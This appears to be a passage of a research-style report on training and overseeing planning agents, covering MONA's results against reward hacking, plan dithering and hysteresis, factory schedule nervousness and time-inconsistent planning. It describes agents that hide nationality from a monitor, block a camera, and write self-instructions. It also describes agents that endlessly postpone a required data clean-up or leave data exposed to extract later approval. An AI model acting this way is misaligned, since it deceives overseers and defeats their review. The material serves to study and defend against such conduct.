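| Test-driven development | Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write correct tests that are trivially easy to pass | Higher measured score, worse programs | Lower measured score, better programs |
| Loan applications | Rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text | Hide the nationality in the wording | Nearly perfect score, using nationality | About 70 percent, the most possible without nationality |
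| Camera Dropbox | Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera with a box, then push in both | Blocks the camera | Pushes in one box |

In all three environments, both methods received the same feedback and differed only in whether training passed later rewards back to earlier actions, so the horizon probably caused the difference in results. Feedback on each step was not enough by itself, since the agents with ordinary training received it too.

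The loan agents with ordinary training learned to cheat by relying on applicants' nationality, in a way that is hard to catch. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A second model watched for any mention of nationality but almost never found one. In one example, the agent described a Welsh applicant's debt-to-income ratio as very low, but wrote that identical figures left an English applicant very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the scores of agents with ordinary training fell sharply, while those of the MONA agents hardly changed.

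The evidence has limits. Only the grid had tasks longer than two steps, the minimum for multi-step hacking. The model was already good at programming, so the researchers told it to write incorrect solutions at first, which they think affected its learning in subtle ways. They also built a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions. They expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the agents never settled on it, so this environment could not show whether MONA prevents it.

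### A replication with a learned overseer

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), the independent researcher Nathan Heath repackaged the published Camera Dropbox code and tested what happens when the approval is imperfect. Heath first confirmed the original contrast from data the DeepMind team had released, without rerunning the training at full length. The agent with ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5 percent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent, while the MONA agent never blocked it and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent.

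Heath then replaced the exact approval with simple models trained on examples to predict it. The best of these agents never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time and mostly failed the task. Heath trained his agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. He acknowledges that an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has little opportunity to cheat.

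The learned approval also weakens the test. It was the predicted chance of intended behaviour minus the predicted chance of hacking, so the overseer had already seen examples labelled as hacks. MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognize the hack. Heath's experiment is therefore better evidence that imperfect approval lowers performance than that it keeps an agent safe.

### When the approver brings the long term back

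If an overseer predicts the consequences of each action too accurately, the short horizon no longer offers any protection. In the table conversion with six steps left, for example, the overseer's rating might be the number of tables that the checker will eventually pass if the agent makes the best use of the remaining steps.

| First action | Passed now | Passed later at best | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
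| Move the checker's settings | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Convert by hand | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Start the script | 0 | 16 | 16 |

An agent that looks one step ahead now moves the settings. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that, with ideal approval of this kind, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the original reward over the whole task. They present this as proof that short-sighted training can in principle reach the best performance. But if the original reward is a flawed count, the policy that scores best on it uses the hack. The overseer in the example should have rated actions by how many correctly converted tables she expected, which would have favoured the script.

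In the loan environment, they showed how easily this goes wrong by letting a frozen copy of the agent finish the task after each rewritten application and using the quality of its decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to make its summaries more or less favourable depending on the applicant's nationality, which led the frozen copy to the profitable decision.

They rank ways of constructing approval by how much each depends on outcomes. At the safe end, the overseer asks whether an action would help her finish the task herself. The main experiments used a less restrictive option, in which she judges how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next. At the other end, she watches the whole task and rates the actions by the final reward, which is ordinary training again. Using a better forecaster can also reintroduce the problem, because traders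 in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score without mentioning that the agent is cheating.

### A short horizon in training and a long one in use

MONA changes the incentives during training, but a trained agent may still end up with long-term aims. A language model has learned from text by people who plan ahead, and it can imitate them. *Partial Agency*, an essay on short-sighted agents, describes a system that gives short-sighted answers during training while its internal values are less short-sighted. Training based only on the answers can't distinguish such a system from one whose values are also short-sighted.

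*Open Problems with Myopia*, which Evan Hubinger co-wrote, uses a button to test whether an agent is short-sighted. Pressing it gives the agent a reward of 1 now but reduces its reward in the next episode by 10. A short-sighted agent should press it every time. An agent that doesn't press it gives up reward now for more later, as does one that behaves well in training only so that it will be deployed.

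Even an agent that cares only about the present episode might refrain from pressing if it assumes that its earlier versions reason exactly as it does. If they all press, each gets 1 and inherits a loss of 10, for a total of −9. If none of them presses, each gets 0. Uncertainty about which episode it is in can have the same effect. If pressing leads to a loss of 10 only in episodes after the thousandth, an agent that sees more than a 10 percent chance of being in one of those episodes does better by refraining.

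These cases are thought experiments that require an agent to reason about itself in unusual ways. More simply, an agent could use one approved action to bind its later behaviour, for example by writing itself a note with instructions for later sessions. In a blog post about MONA, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept that an agent could bind itself this way if it reasons about its own goals while working. Training would not reward this, but would not necessarily prevent it. A reviewer who approves actions one at a time should therefore closely check any action that changes the agent's memory, permissions or future instructions.

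### What short horizons cost

Leading players thought AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol was a mistake, and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer who rated each move by her own understanding would have given it a low rating, and Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would probably never have found it. They accept this loss because an overseer often can't tell a brilliant move she doesn't understand from a harmful one. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of that time, and recommended trying closer monitoring for reward hacking first.

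MONA agents can still surpass their overseer. If the approval consists of accurate estimates of how well an expert would do after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every starting point, because it can pick a better action than the expert would have chosen. It can also work much faster.

A reader of the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues doubted that the method would work for a computer-using agent, because the agent might learn to please its overseer without getting anything done. A co-author replied that an overseer who wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu can then approve going back, and would probably not make the same mistake twice. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but would still book the table. The co-author also recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action. Nobody has yet shown how such an agent compares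 with one that learns from outcomes.

A developer may be able to choose a horizon that is long enough for the task but too short for tampering. In Camera Dropbox, agents with a very short horizon and poor approval failed the task, and agents with a long horizon blocked the camera. Over a range of horizons in between, agents pushed in one box and stopped, even when the approval was noisy. This range exists because blocking the camera takes more steps than doing the job properly. In the table conversion, the script and the tampering take equally long to set up, so there is no such range.

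### Commitment and horizon together

MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming environment, some agents wrote a function that listed the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and too small, by a safe margin, for the agent to do unacceptable harm. So limiting how far ahead the agent optimizes also requires limiting how much it commits to in each step.

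The table shows which risks each combination limits. Commitment means the amount of work between two reviews, since an agent can make many one-step plans before anyone reviews its work.

| | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| **Short commitment** | Limits the harm before the next review and the incentive to prepare later hacks. Single actions that only look good remain a risk. | Limits the harm before the next review. A series of harmless-looking steps can still lead to an outcome that nobody approved. |
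| **Long commitment** | Limits the incentive to prepare later hacks. Small harms can add up before anyone looks. | Limits neither. Safety depends on the first approval and on whatever constraints and backup the executor carries. |

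## Why do frequently revised plans waver, and how is wavering damped?

Frequently revised plans waver when two options are almost equally good, because a small error in the latest observation is enough to change the choice. Planners damp the wavering by making the current plan harder to replace, which also makes them slower to respond to some real changes.

### A walker between two huts

A walker stands at position 0 on a straight path with huts at −10 and +10. She wants to reach either hut, and each step moves her by 1. Before every step, she reads her position from a device whose error alternates between +1.5 and −1.5, and heads for the hut that looks nearer.

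| True position | Reading | Nearer hut by the reading | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | +10 | +1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −10 | −1 |
| 0 | 1.5 | +10 | +1 |

She moves between 0 and 1 forever. This is dithering, which means switching back and forth between nearly equal plans and completing neither. Each plan is the best one for the reading she has, but she would reach a hut in about ten steps if she kept to either. Dithering is one source of plan churn, which includes all changes to planned work from one replanning to the next, even those made for good reasons.

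The reviewer's rule from the stability proof doesn't prevent this, because it allows any new plan that costs no more than the rest of the old one. At position 1 the old plan seems to need 10.5 more steps and the new one 9.5, so a reviewer who relies on the same readings accepts every reversal.

### Why faster replanning makes it worse

If the walker instead takes a reading after every tenth of a step, alternating errors of just over 0.1 are enough to trap her, down from just over 1. Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues (2007) prove in *Hybrid MPC* that every controller without memory, meaning one whose action depends only on the latest measurement, has this weakness when it has to choose between separate goals or between two ways round an obstacle.

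Let δ be the furthest the system can move between two measurements. Some positions lead to the left goal and the rest lead to the right one, so a border separates them.

1. Suppose the system is on the left side, less than δ from the border. Some point on the right side is then less than δ away from it.
2. An error smaller than δ can make the reading show that point, and the controller makes the move that suits it.
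3. If the move takes the system across the border, the system is still less than δ from the border, because the move was shorter than δ.
4. If the system stays on the left, compare its position with the place where the same move would have led from the point in the reading. That place is on the right side and less than δ away, so the border runs between the two.
5. Either way, the system is again less than δ from the border, and another small error can hold it there.

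Random errors are rarely so well timed, so the proof describes the worst case. The problem also disappears with only one goal, because the system ends up within a distance of the goal proportional to the error, however often it measures.

Tuna and colleagues simulated a vehicle that approached a block at constant speed and had to pass above or below it. The block was 1 unit high, and the position readings had random errors of up to 0.8. In 50,000 runs, the vehicle crashed 5,110 times when it replanned every 0.1 time units and 6,125 times when it replanned every 0.001. The average number of switches between the two routes rose from 2.6 to 263 per run.

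### Keeping the old plan unless the new one is much better

The walker could escape by looking only at every second step. She would be at 2 by her second reading, which would show 0.5, and she would carry on towards +10. But she would miss anything that happened between readings. Tuna and colleagues therefore let the controller observe at every step and also remember its last decision. It replaces the old plan only if

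```
cost of the old plan  >  μ × cost of the best new plan,     with μ greater than 1.
```

Engineers call such behaviour hysteresis. A thermostat has it if it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that at 20 degrees the heating stays as it was. With μ = 1.2, the walker's journey goes like this:

| True position | Reading | Steps to −10 | Steps to +10 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
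| 0 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | Head for +10 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 9.5 | 10.5 | Keep going, since 10.5 is less than 1.2 × 9.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 13.5 | 6.5 | Keep going |
| 3 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | Keep going |

She reaches the hut after ten steps. She would turn back only if a reading fell below −0.91. With μ = 1.2, errors of up to 0.9 can't trap her however short her steps are. Errors of 1.5 would trap her again if she took a reading every tenth of a step, so she would need a larger μ.

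The rule also reduced the simulated vehicle's crashes. With μ at about 2.7, crashes fell from 5,110 to 47 at the slowest replanning rate and from 6,125 to 298 at the fastest. With μ at about 4.5, the vehicle did not crash at any replanning rate.

In another version, the controller stores the next few actions of its plan and compares the best plan that starts with those actions to the best plan overall. Tuna and colleagues tested this on a vehicle blocked by an obstacle that moved to intercept it. An ordinary controller got stuck, because whenever it went right the obstacle followed, and the left route then looked shorter. With five stored actions and μ = 1.4, the vehicle kept going right and got past. The measurements were accurate in this test, so a planner can dither even without measurement error if something in its surroundings reacts to its choices.

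A large μ can keep the walker on a plan that has become much worse than the alternative. Suppose she is at 3 when she learns that a flood has lengthened the route to the hut at +10, which is now 25 steps away, while the other hut is 13 steps away. With μ = 1.2 she turns round, but with μ = 2 she walks the 25 steps. Tuna and colleagues warn that too large a value makes a system "obstinate rather than decisive". They call their findings preliminary, and they have no general method for choosing μ.

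### Nervous factories

Factories had the same trouble with software for material requirements planning (MRP), which works backwards from a schedule of finished products to the orders for parts. Suppose each production run costs $100 to set up, and storing a unit for a week costs $1. Customers want 60 units in week 3 and 80 in week 4, so the cheapest schedule is one run of 140 units in week 3, which costs $180. A week later, the forecast for week 5 comes in at 50 units.

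| Schedule | Setups | Storage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 in week 3, 50 in week 5 (keeps the planned run) | $200 | $80 | $280 |
| 60 in week 3, 130 in week 4 | $200 | $50 | $250 |

The software switches to the second schedule to save $30, although the forecasts for weeks 3 and 4 haven't changed. The supplier who had prepared parts for 140 units now has to rearrange its work. Production planners call this schedule nervousness.

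Steele (1975) and Mather both treated nervousness as a problem for managers. Kazan, Nagi and Rump (2000), in *New lot-sizing formulations for less nervous production schedules*, summarize the causes they listed, including changes in orders and forecasts, supplier breakdowns, scrap and record errors. Later researchers put a price on schedule changes. Carlson, Jucker and Kropp added a charge for each newly scheduled run. Kazan and colleagues argue that cancelling a run or altering its size also costs money, and they allow a higher charge for earlier periods. If the factory in the example charged $20 for the new run in week 4 and 50 cents for each of the 80 units cut from week 3, the second schedule would cost $310 and the software would keep the first.

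The alternative is to freeze the near part of the schedule. Blackburn, Kropp and Millen (1986), in *A Comparison of Strategies to Dampen Nervousness in MRP Systems*, simulated five remedies for the nervousness that arises when the planning horizon rolls forward. Freezing and a charge for changes did best under most conditions. Neither safety stock nor ordering exactly what each period needs after the first production stage was cost-effective. The study did not test uncertain demand, which is the main reason many factories change their schedules.

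Sridharan, Berry and Udayabhanu (1987), in *Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons*, found in simulations that freezing up to half of the planning horizon only marginally affected production and inventory costs under a wide range of conditions. Freezing a number of planned orders worked better than freezing a number of periods.

Zhao and Lee (1993) studied products with several levels of parts and found that replanning less often lowered total cost and instability and improved service to customers, whether or not demand was certain. Frequent replanning can do harm even when each new plan uses better information, because an optimal schedule for one horizon isn't necessarily optimal when the horizon rolls forward. Kazan and colleagues note that a simple rule of thumb often beats the exact method for this reason.

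A factory can choose the replanning interval and the frozen interval separately, as Lin and colleagues (1994) do. It might replan every week and keep the next four weeks fixed.

### Repairing a plan instead of replacing it

In automated planning, a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. When something unexpected happens, it can plan again from scratch or adapt the old plan. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compared the two and found that adapting kept more of the old plan and could also be more efficient. "Stability" here means how similar the new plan is to the old one, which is different from a controller's stability.

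One way to measure the difference between two plans is to count the actions that appear in only one of them. If an agent drops a backup from its plan and adds a test, the distance is 2. Saetti and Scala (2022), in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, built a method that finds the plan with the smallest possible distance from the old one. It gives a penalty of 1 for each new action and each dropped action, and no penalty for keeping an old action.

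The method was tested on standard planning problems after a few random actions had disturbed the starting state. With a planner called Lama, the average distance between the old and new plans in one puzzle domain fell from 65 to 13, and Lama solved 263 of the 348 problems instead of 247. In another domain, where the plans were very long, the distance rose from 605 to 1,160. The method also ignores the plan's ordinary cost, so it may choose a slow or expensive plan because it resembles the old one.

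Saetti and Scala think similarity matters most when people have already put a lot of effort into checking a plan. The distance measure ignores the order of actions, which is a serious gap for that purpose. A plan that tests a new database and then deletes the old one has a distance of 0 from a plan that deletes the old one before testing the new one.

### Bold and cautious agents

People also stick to plans without repeatedly proving that those plans are best. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that an intention is a commitment that resists reconsideration. Someone who intends to catch the noon train can arrange the rest of the day around it and agree to meet a friend at the other end, because whether to travel is already settled. Rao and Georgeff (1995) cite him in their account of software agents with beliefs, desires and intentions, and say that these attitudes are critical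 to good performance when an agent has limited resources for deliberation.

But a commitment that never gives way is dangerous. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) state formally that an agent may drop a goal once it has achieved the goal or believes it can't be achieved. Knowing when to check is harder, because ideally an agent would reconsider only when that would change its mind, and it can't know this without reconsidering.

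Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared bold simulated agents, which finished their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious ones, which reconsidered after every action. The bold agents did better when the simulated world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent their time deliberating. The cautious agents did better when it changed fast, because the bold ones pursued opportunities that no longer existed.

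The simple model of replanning costs gives the same pattern. If a new plan costs 8, the best segment is eight steps long when each step of delay adds 0.25 to the cost of the next step, and two steps long when it adds 4.

The factory simulations seem to contradict this, since replanning less often helped there even when demand was uncertain. This is probably because a forecast that rises this week may fall again next week, while an opportunity that has disappeared is a settled fact. Each change of plan also costs a factory money through its suppliers and machines, whereas a simulated agent that changes direction loses only some computation and the wasted steps.

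### Churn in language-model agents

A language-model agent can waver even when its observations are perfect, because the model may write a different plan each time it receives the same prompt. *IntentCUA* (2026) measures this for a computer-operating agent by running its planner five times on each of 286 tasks. A part of the plan counts as consistent only if its steps closely match in all five runs. The paper reports high repeatability, including on unfamiliar data, and attributes this to the structure its system imposes on each step.

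*ReHoPER* (2026) measures churn during a task. The model plans a chain of questions, works on the next one, and plans again. After replanning, the model frequently asked a different question from the one the old plan had scheduled. These changes were rarer in a task with a natural order, such as going through words one by one. The count includes both useful corrections and wavering. Planning several times from the same state, as in the computer-use test, would show how much of the change happens without any new information.

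More change to a plan isn't always worse. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents explored a website and then revised plans written in ordinary language. The share of perfect matches with human plans fell from 60.6 to 56.1 percent, but the agents completed considerably more of the subgoals in the revised plans.

Two studies of replanning frequency reach opposite results. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent replans only when its partner's behaviour contradicts what the agent expected. The table shows one setting from the study.

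| When the agent replans | Replans per episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The partner contradicts its expectations | 2 | 1,533 |
| Every ten steps | 43 | 1,490 |
| The partner finishes a subtask or holds a relevant item | 169 | 1,510 |
| A second model decides | 119 | 1,480 |

The extra replans brought no benefit. In *PilotRL* (2025), however, an agent that updated its plan every five steps had a success rate 14.96 percent lower than one that updated at every step. The agent that updated every five steps also took longer routes, averaging 24.5 steps, compared with 18.2 for one that updated every two steps. The researchers had trained the model to update at every step, so it had no training at the two longer intervals.

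An agent that replans on a fixed schedule may also need more computation for each successive plan. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) points out that the replanning prompt grows with the task's history, which makes the calls slower and less predictable. It proposes a separate controller that decides whether a new plan is worth a call and how large the prompt may be.

### What each remedy gives up

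The walker escapes with any of four remedies, and each leaves her blind to something different.

| Remedy | Setting that frees the walker | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Longer commitment | A reading every second step | All news between readings |
| Switching threshold | μ = 1.2 | Any new plan that isn't at least a sixth cheaper |
| Charge for changes | 1.5 steps for changing huts | Any saving smaller than the charge |
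| Freezing | The next three steps always fixed | Quick reactions, even to large changes |

The remedies differ when the hut at +10 closes while she is at 3. With a threshold or a charge, she turns back at once, because a plan that can't succeed is worse than any alternative. If she takes a reading only every second step, she learns of the closure at 4 and loses two steps. If her next three steps are frozen, she has to walk to 6 before she can turn, which adds six steps. A frozen plan therefore needs an exception for emergencies, and a constraint should override every remedy.

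A ratio threshold also allows larger differences as the task grows. If the huts were 1,000 steps away, μ = 1.2 would let the walker continue to a hut up to about 180 steps further than the other one. A fixed margin avoids this. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a path planner that accepts a new plan only if its cost is lower by a set amount, then carries out the first few steps without reconsidering unless something overrides them. It also averages the fluctuating parts of the cost, which removes some of the noise before the decision. But a margin of 1.5 steps that suits the walker would be meaningless for a factory, so someone has to set the margin for each task.

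Unlike either kind of threshold, a charge can depend on what changes. Moving a run in week 12 may cost almost nothing, while moving one in week 1 stops a machine. But someone has to estimate all these costs, and the cost of annoying a supplier is hard to estimate.

### The cost of reading every new version

Churn creates more work when a person has to approve each version. Suppose an agent that moves a company's records has a plan of 20 steps and, after carrying out each step, submits a new version of the rest. A reviewer who reads every version in full reads 20 steps, then 19, then 18, and so on, for a total of 210 steps.

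| What the reviewer reads | Steps read |
|---|---|
| The first version only, because nothing changes | 20 |
| Only the changes, when a tenth of the steps change each time | 39 |
| Only the changes, when half of the steps change each time | 115 |
| Every version in full, with a new one after every fifth step | 50 |
| Every version in full, with a new one after every step | 210 |

Reading only the changes to a plan is risky, because a change to one step can alter the effect of another that stays the same. "Delete the old database" is reasonable after a step that checks the new copy, but dangerous if the agent has removed the check. A useful list of changes would therefore also show every later step that depends on them.

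Thresholds save the reviewer more, because the agent submits a new version only if the old plan no longer works or the new one is much better. In the meantime, the agent must carry out the old plan, because even small unsubmitted changes would mean following a plan that nobody had approved. The agent uses its own cost estimates to judge which versions are much better, so the reviewer should occasionally check a few of the versions it didn't submit.

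## Can replanning undo a plan when nothing new has been learned?

Yes, a planner can abandon its earlier plan even when everything has happened as the plan predicted. This is time inconsistency, which *Inconsistent Planning* (2021) describes as changing an optimal plan "without new circumstances". Dithering needs a misleading observation or a reaction from outside, but time inconsistency can occur with perfect measurements and a perfect model. It can come from a moving planning window, from preferences that change as a date gets closer, or from other people's expectations about the next plan.

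### The clean-up that never happens

Suppose the agent that moves a company's records leaves temporary copies of customer data behind. Deleting them takes 3 units of effort, and the reviewer requires every plan to delete them within the next three slots. The agent plans three slots, carries out the first and then submits a new plan. It discounts future effort by 10% per slot, so the clean-up counts as 3 units now, 2.7 in the next slot and 2.43 in the one after.

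| Review | Slots in the plan | Slot chosen for the clean-up | Cost as the agent sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 3 | 2.43 |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 5 | 2.43 |

Every plan the reviewer approves includes the clean-up, but the agent never carries it out. A reviewer who checks each plan separately finds nothing wrong.

A fixed deadline prevents this. If the agent must delete the copies by slot 3, regardless of when it reviews the plan, then only slot 3 is left at the third review, and the agent deletes them then, accepting the loss of 3.

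Requiring the cost to fall from one review to the next also works, if the agent has to carry on with the old plan whenever the new one fails to meet this requirement. The first plan cost 2.43 when the reviewer approved it. The second would also cost 2.43, so she rejects it, and the agent carries on with the first plan and reaches the clean-up in slot 3.

The reviewer's rule from the stability proof is not enough, because it compares the new plan with the rest of the old one as seen from the present. At review 2 the old clean-up is one slot away and costs 2.7, so moving it to slot 4 looks like an improvement. In the proof, the value falls at each step by at least the cost of that step, but leaving the copies in place costs the agent nothing. If leaving them there cost more than 0.3 per slot, the agent would delete them at once.

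A moving window can also improve a plan. In the first worked example of receding-horizon control, it did so by changing a planned push from −0.2 to −0.24.

### Preferences that change as the date approaches

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz argues that a person who is free to reconsider a spending plan generally won't keep to it, even if everything she expected comes true. He distinguishes two reasons for giving a future pleasure a particular weight. Champagne on 26 September may matter because it is his birthday, and this weight stays the same as the day approaches. It may also matter less because the day is far off, and this weight changes with every day that passes.

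Discounting by distance in time keeps plans consistent only if the rate is constant. The weight of 1957 relative to 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so a person replanning in 1957 keeps the plan she made the year before. The agent with the temporary copies discounts at a constant rate, so its preferences don't cause the delay. Strotz's result also requires that the constraints not depend on the present date. A deadline of "by slot 3" meets this condition, but "within three slots from now" doesn't.

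In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) give an example of a discount rate that isn't constant. They expect that in February virtually everyone would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but that when 1 April comes, most people would put it off. A simple model of this present bias multiplies everything in the future by the same factor β. With β = ½, the seven hours and the eight hours count as 3.5 and 4 in February, but as 7 and 4 on 1 April.

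The outcome depends on whether the planner foresees her own change of mind. A naive planner believes she will carry out her present plan. A sophisticated planner has the same preferences but knows what she will want later. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare the two using an example in which a person must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13, and β is again ½.

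| Week | Naive planner | Sophisticated planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waits, because 3 now is worse than 2.5 for week 2 | Waits, because 3 now is worse than 2.5 for week 2 |
| 2 | Waits, because 5 now is worse than 4 for week 3 | Writes, because waiting would mean week 4, which costs 6.5 |
| 3 | Waits, because 8 now is worse than 6.5 for week 4 | |
| 4 | Has to write, and misses the best film | |

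A planner without present bias writes the report in week 1. The naive planner is in the same position as the agent with the clean-up, except that she has a fixed deadline and gives up the most by waiting until then.

Foresight can also do harm. In a second story, the person has a coupon for one of the same four films. Without the bias, she waits for the best one. The naive planner holds out until week 3. The sophisticated planner knows she would give in during week 3, so she would have no reason to wait in week 2 and therefore has none in week 1, when she sees the worst film.

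O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that both patterns hold generally in their model, in which a task must be done exactly once. If the task's cost is immediate, a naive planner with even a very slight bias can lose almost everything at stake, because small delays add up. A sophisticated planner with a slight bias loses little. If the reward is immediate, the sophisticated planner is at risk instead. O'Donoghue and Rabin are cautious about applying this to people, who may learn from experience, but they also note that people who know they are too optimistic about projects are often still too optimistic about the current one.

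### How much effort can be wasted

Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, turn such stories into a path problem. The planner has to get from a start to a goal through a network of states, and each link has a cost. At every state she finds the path that looks cheapest when all costs after the next link count for β times their size, follows that one link, and calculates again. This is receding-horizon control with m = 1 and a horizon that reaches the goal, so looking further ahead can't help her. With β = ½, one of their networks gives these costs:

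| Path and link costs | True cost | Seen from the start | Seen from state c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a and b: 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 | |
| Through c and d: 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| Through c and e: 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 | 10 |

She sets off for c, intending to go on to d, but then turns to e instead. She ends up on the highest-cost of the three paths, although it did not look best when she set off.

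The waste can be much greater. The economist George Akerlof once had to post a parcel, and each day he decided to do it the next day, until months later a friend offered to send it with a larger shipment. In Kleinberg and Oren's version, the cost of sending the parcel rises each day. Suppose it starts at 1 and rises by 50% a day. A planner with β = ½ compares 1 today with ½ × 1.5 = 0.75 for tomorrow, so she waits. The next day both costs are 50% higher, so she waits again. After ten delays, sending the parcel costs about 58.

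There is a limit to how fast this can grow. She follows a link only if

```
cost of the link + β × cheapest cost of finishing afterwards
      ≤  cheapest cost of finishing now
```

so the cheapest cost of finishing can grow by a factor of at most 1/β at each step. With β = ½ it can double. Kleinberg and Oren also prove that the waste can grow exponentially with the size of the network only if a fixed share of the network has the shape of the parcel problem, which is a chain of states with a way to the goal from each. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014) confirms their conjecture that this shape is the worst case. Later models let the bias vary at random from step to step, and *Present-Biased Optimization* (2020) reports that the worst-case waste may then be exponential or constant, depending on how the bias varies.

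### When others anticipate the next plan

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott found the same problem in a government whose preferences never change. The best outcome may be that nobody builds in a flood plain, but if houses do go up, it is best to protect them. Suppose the houses are worth $2 million more to their owners there than elsewhere, a dam costs $10 million, and floods would cost $15 million. A government that always does what is best from now on will build the dam once the houses are there. People know this, so they build the houses, and society loses $8 million. A law against building there would prevent the loss if it were certain to hold.

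Their main example is inflation. Unemployment falls below its usual level only if inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose the usual level is 5 percent, each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point, and the government wants to minimize the square of inflation plus four times unemployment. Its best choice is then 2 percent inflation, whatever people expect.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
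|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government keeps a rule of zero inflation | 0 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| It breaks the rule by surprise | 0 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| People expect it to choose afresh each time | 2 | 2 | 5 | 24 |

The surprise is tempting at 16, but people soon expect it, and everyone ends up with more inflation and the same unemployment. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses how surprising it was that this happens even when all households are identical. A government with discretion can't choose to have people believe beforehand that it will follow a rule. Before 1977, as Fischer (1988) recalls, discretion seemed at least as good as any rule because the government could always choose to do what the rule required.

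A longer horizon or a better terminal cost would not solve this, because Kydland and Prescott's government already values the whole future correctly. The problem arises because other people's earlier decisions depend on the government's later plans, whereas control theory assumes that the present depends only on the past and the current action.

They also simulated a government that repeatedly estimates how firms respond to an investment tax credit, chooses the best policy for that estimate, and estimates again after firms have adapted. In one case the economy improved for two rounds, then declined until it was clearly worse off than if the government had left the credit alone. In another, the swings grew with each round. The process usually settled on a policy, but a simple fixed rule could always do better. The weights in the government's objective were assumptions, so the results show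 what can happen but not how often. The argument requires only that people can partly predict the government's decisions, not that they forecast perfectly.

### Binding the planner, or leaving it free

Strotz describes two responses to time inconsistency. A person can bind her later self, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Strotz took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he earned less interest that way. If she can't bind herself, she can look for the best plan among those she will actually follow, as the sophisticated report writer does when she settles for week 2.

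An intermediate deadline is a mild way to bind someone to a plan. In Kleinberg and Oren's example, a student has three weeks to finish two projects. A week with no project takes 1 unit of effort, a week with one takes 4, and a week with both takes 9. Passing is worth 16 on the same scale, but she halves all future effort and rewards (β = ½), so it counts as only 8. In week 2, with neither project done, she leaves both for week 3, because 1 + 4.5 is less than 4 + 2. In week 3 the projects take 9 units of effort and passing still counts as 8, so she drops the course. If the instructor requires one project by the end of week 2, she can no longer leave both for week 3, and she finishes. Choosing which options to remove is harder in a large network. *Computational issues* proves that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

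Kydland and Prescott suggest that governments adopt simple rules, so that anyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. A legislature could also have each new rule take effect only after two years, so that no change takes anyone by surprise.

Binding can be a mistake, because the world can change too. Strotz thinks people rarely bind themselves because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities and will give something up to keep their options open. Suppose keeping temporary copies forever would cost the company 5, but there is a probability p that it will need them, in which case deleting them would cost 20. A binding deadline for deleting them is then worthwhile if 20p is less than 5, that is, if p is below a quarter.

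An exception for new information keeps most of the benefit of both. The planner may change the plan if it can point to something the old plan didn't predict, and otherwise must keep to it. This rule also blocks harmless improvements, like the change from −0.2 to −0.24, unless the reviewer allows new plans that pass the falling-cost test.

### Approving each segment as if it were the last

An approval covers one segment, but the reason for granting it often depends on the next one. Suppose moving the orders is worth 5 to the company, leaving exposed copies behind would cost it 6, and deleting them afterwards would cost 3. Encrypting everything during the move would cost 4 and leave nothing to clean up.

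| First segment | Value if the second segment follows | Value if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Move the orders and delete the copies in the next segment | 2 | −1 |
| Move the orders with encryption | 1 | 1 |

A reviewer who expects the second segment to be carried out chooses the first row. But her first approval doesn't guarantee this, because the agent can postpone the second segment at each review or lose interest without any change in the facts. In Kleinberg and Oren's smallest example, the first step towards a reward of 7 costs 1 and the second costs 4. With β = ½, the planner weighs a cost of 3 against a reward of 3.5 and starts, then weighs 4 against 3.5 and stops. The agent may also leave the copies on purpose, expecting that once they exist the reviewer will approve whatever it takes to remove them, as the government does with the dam.

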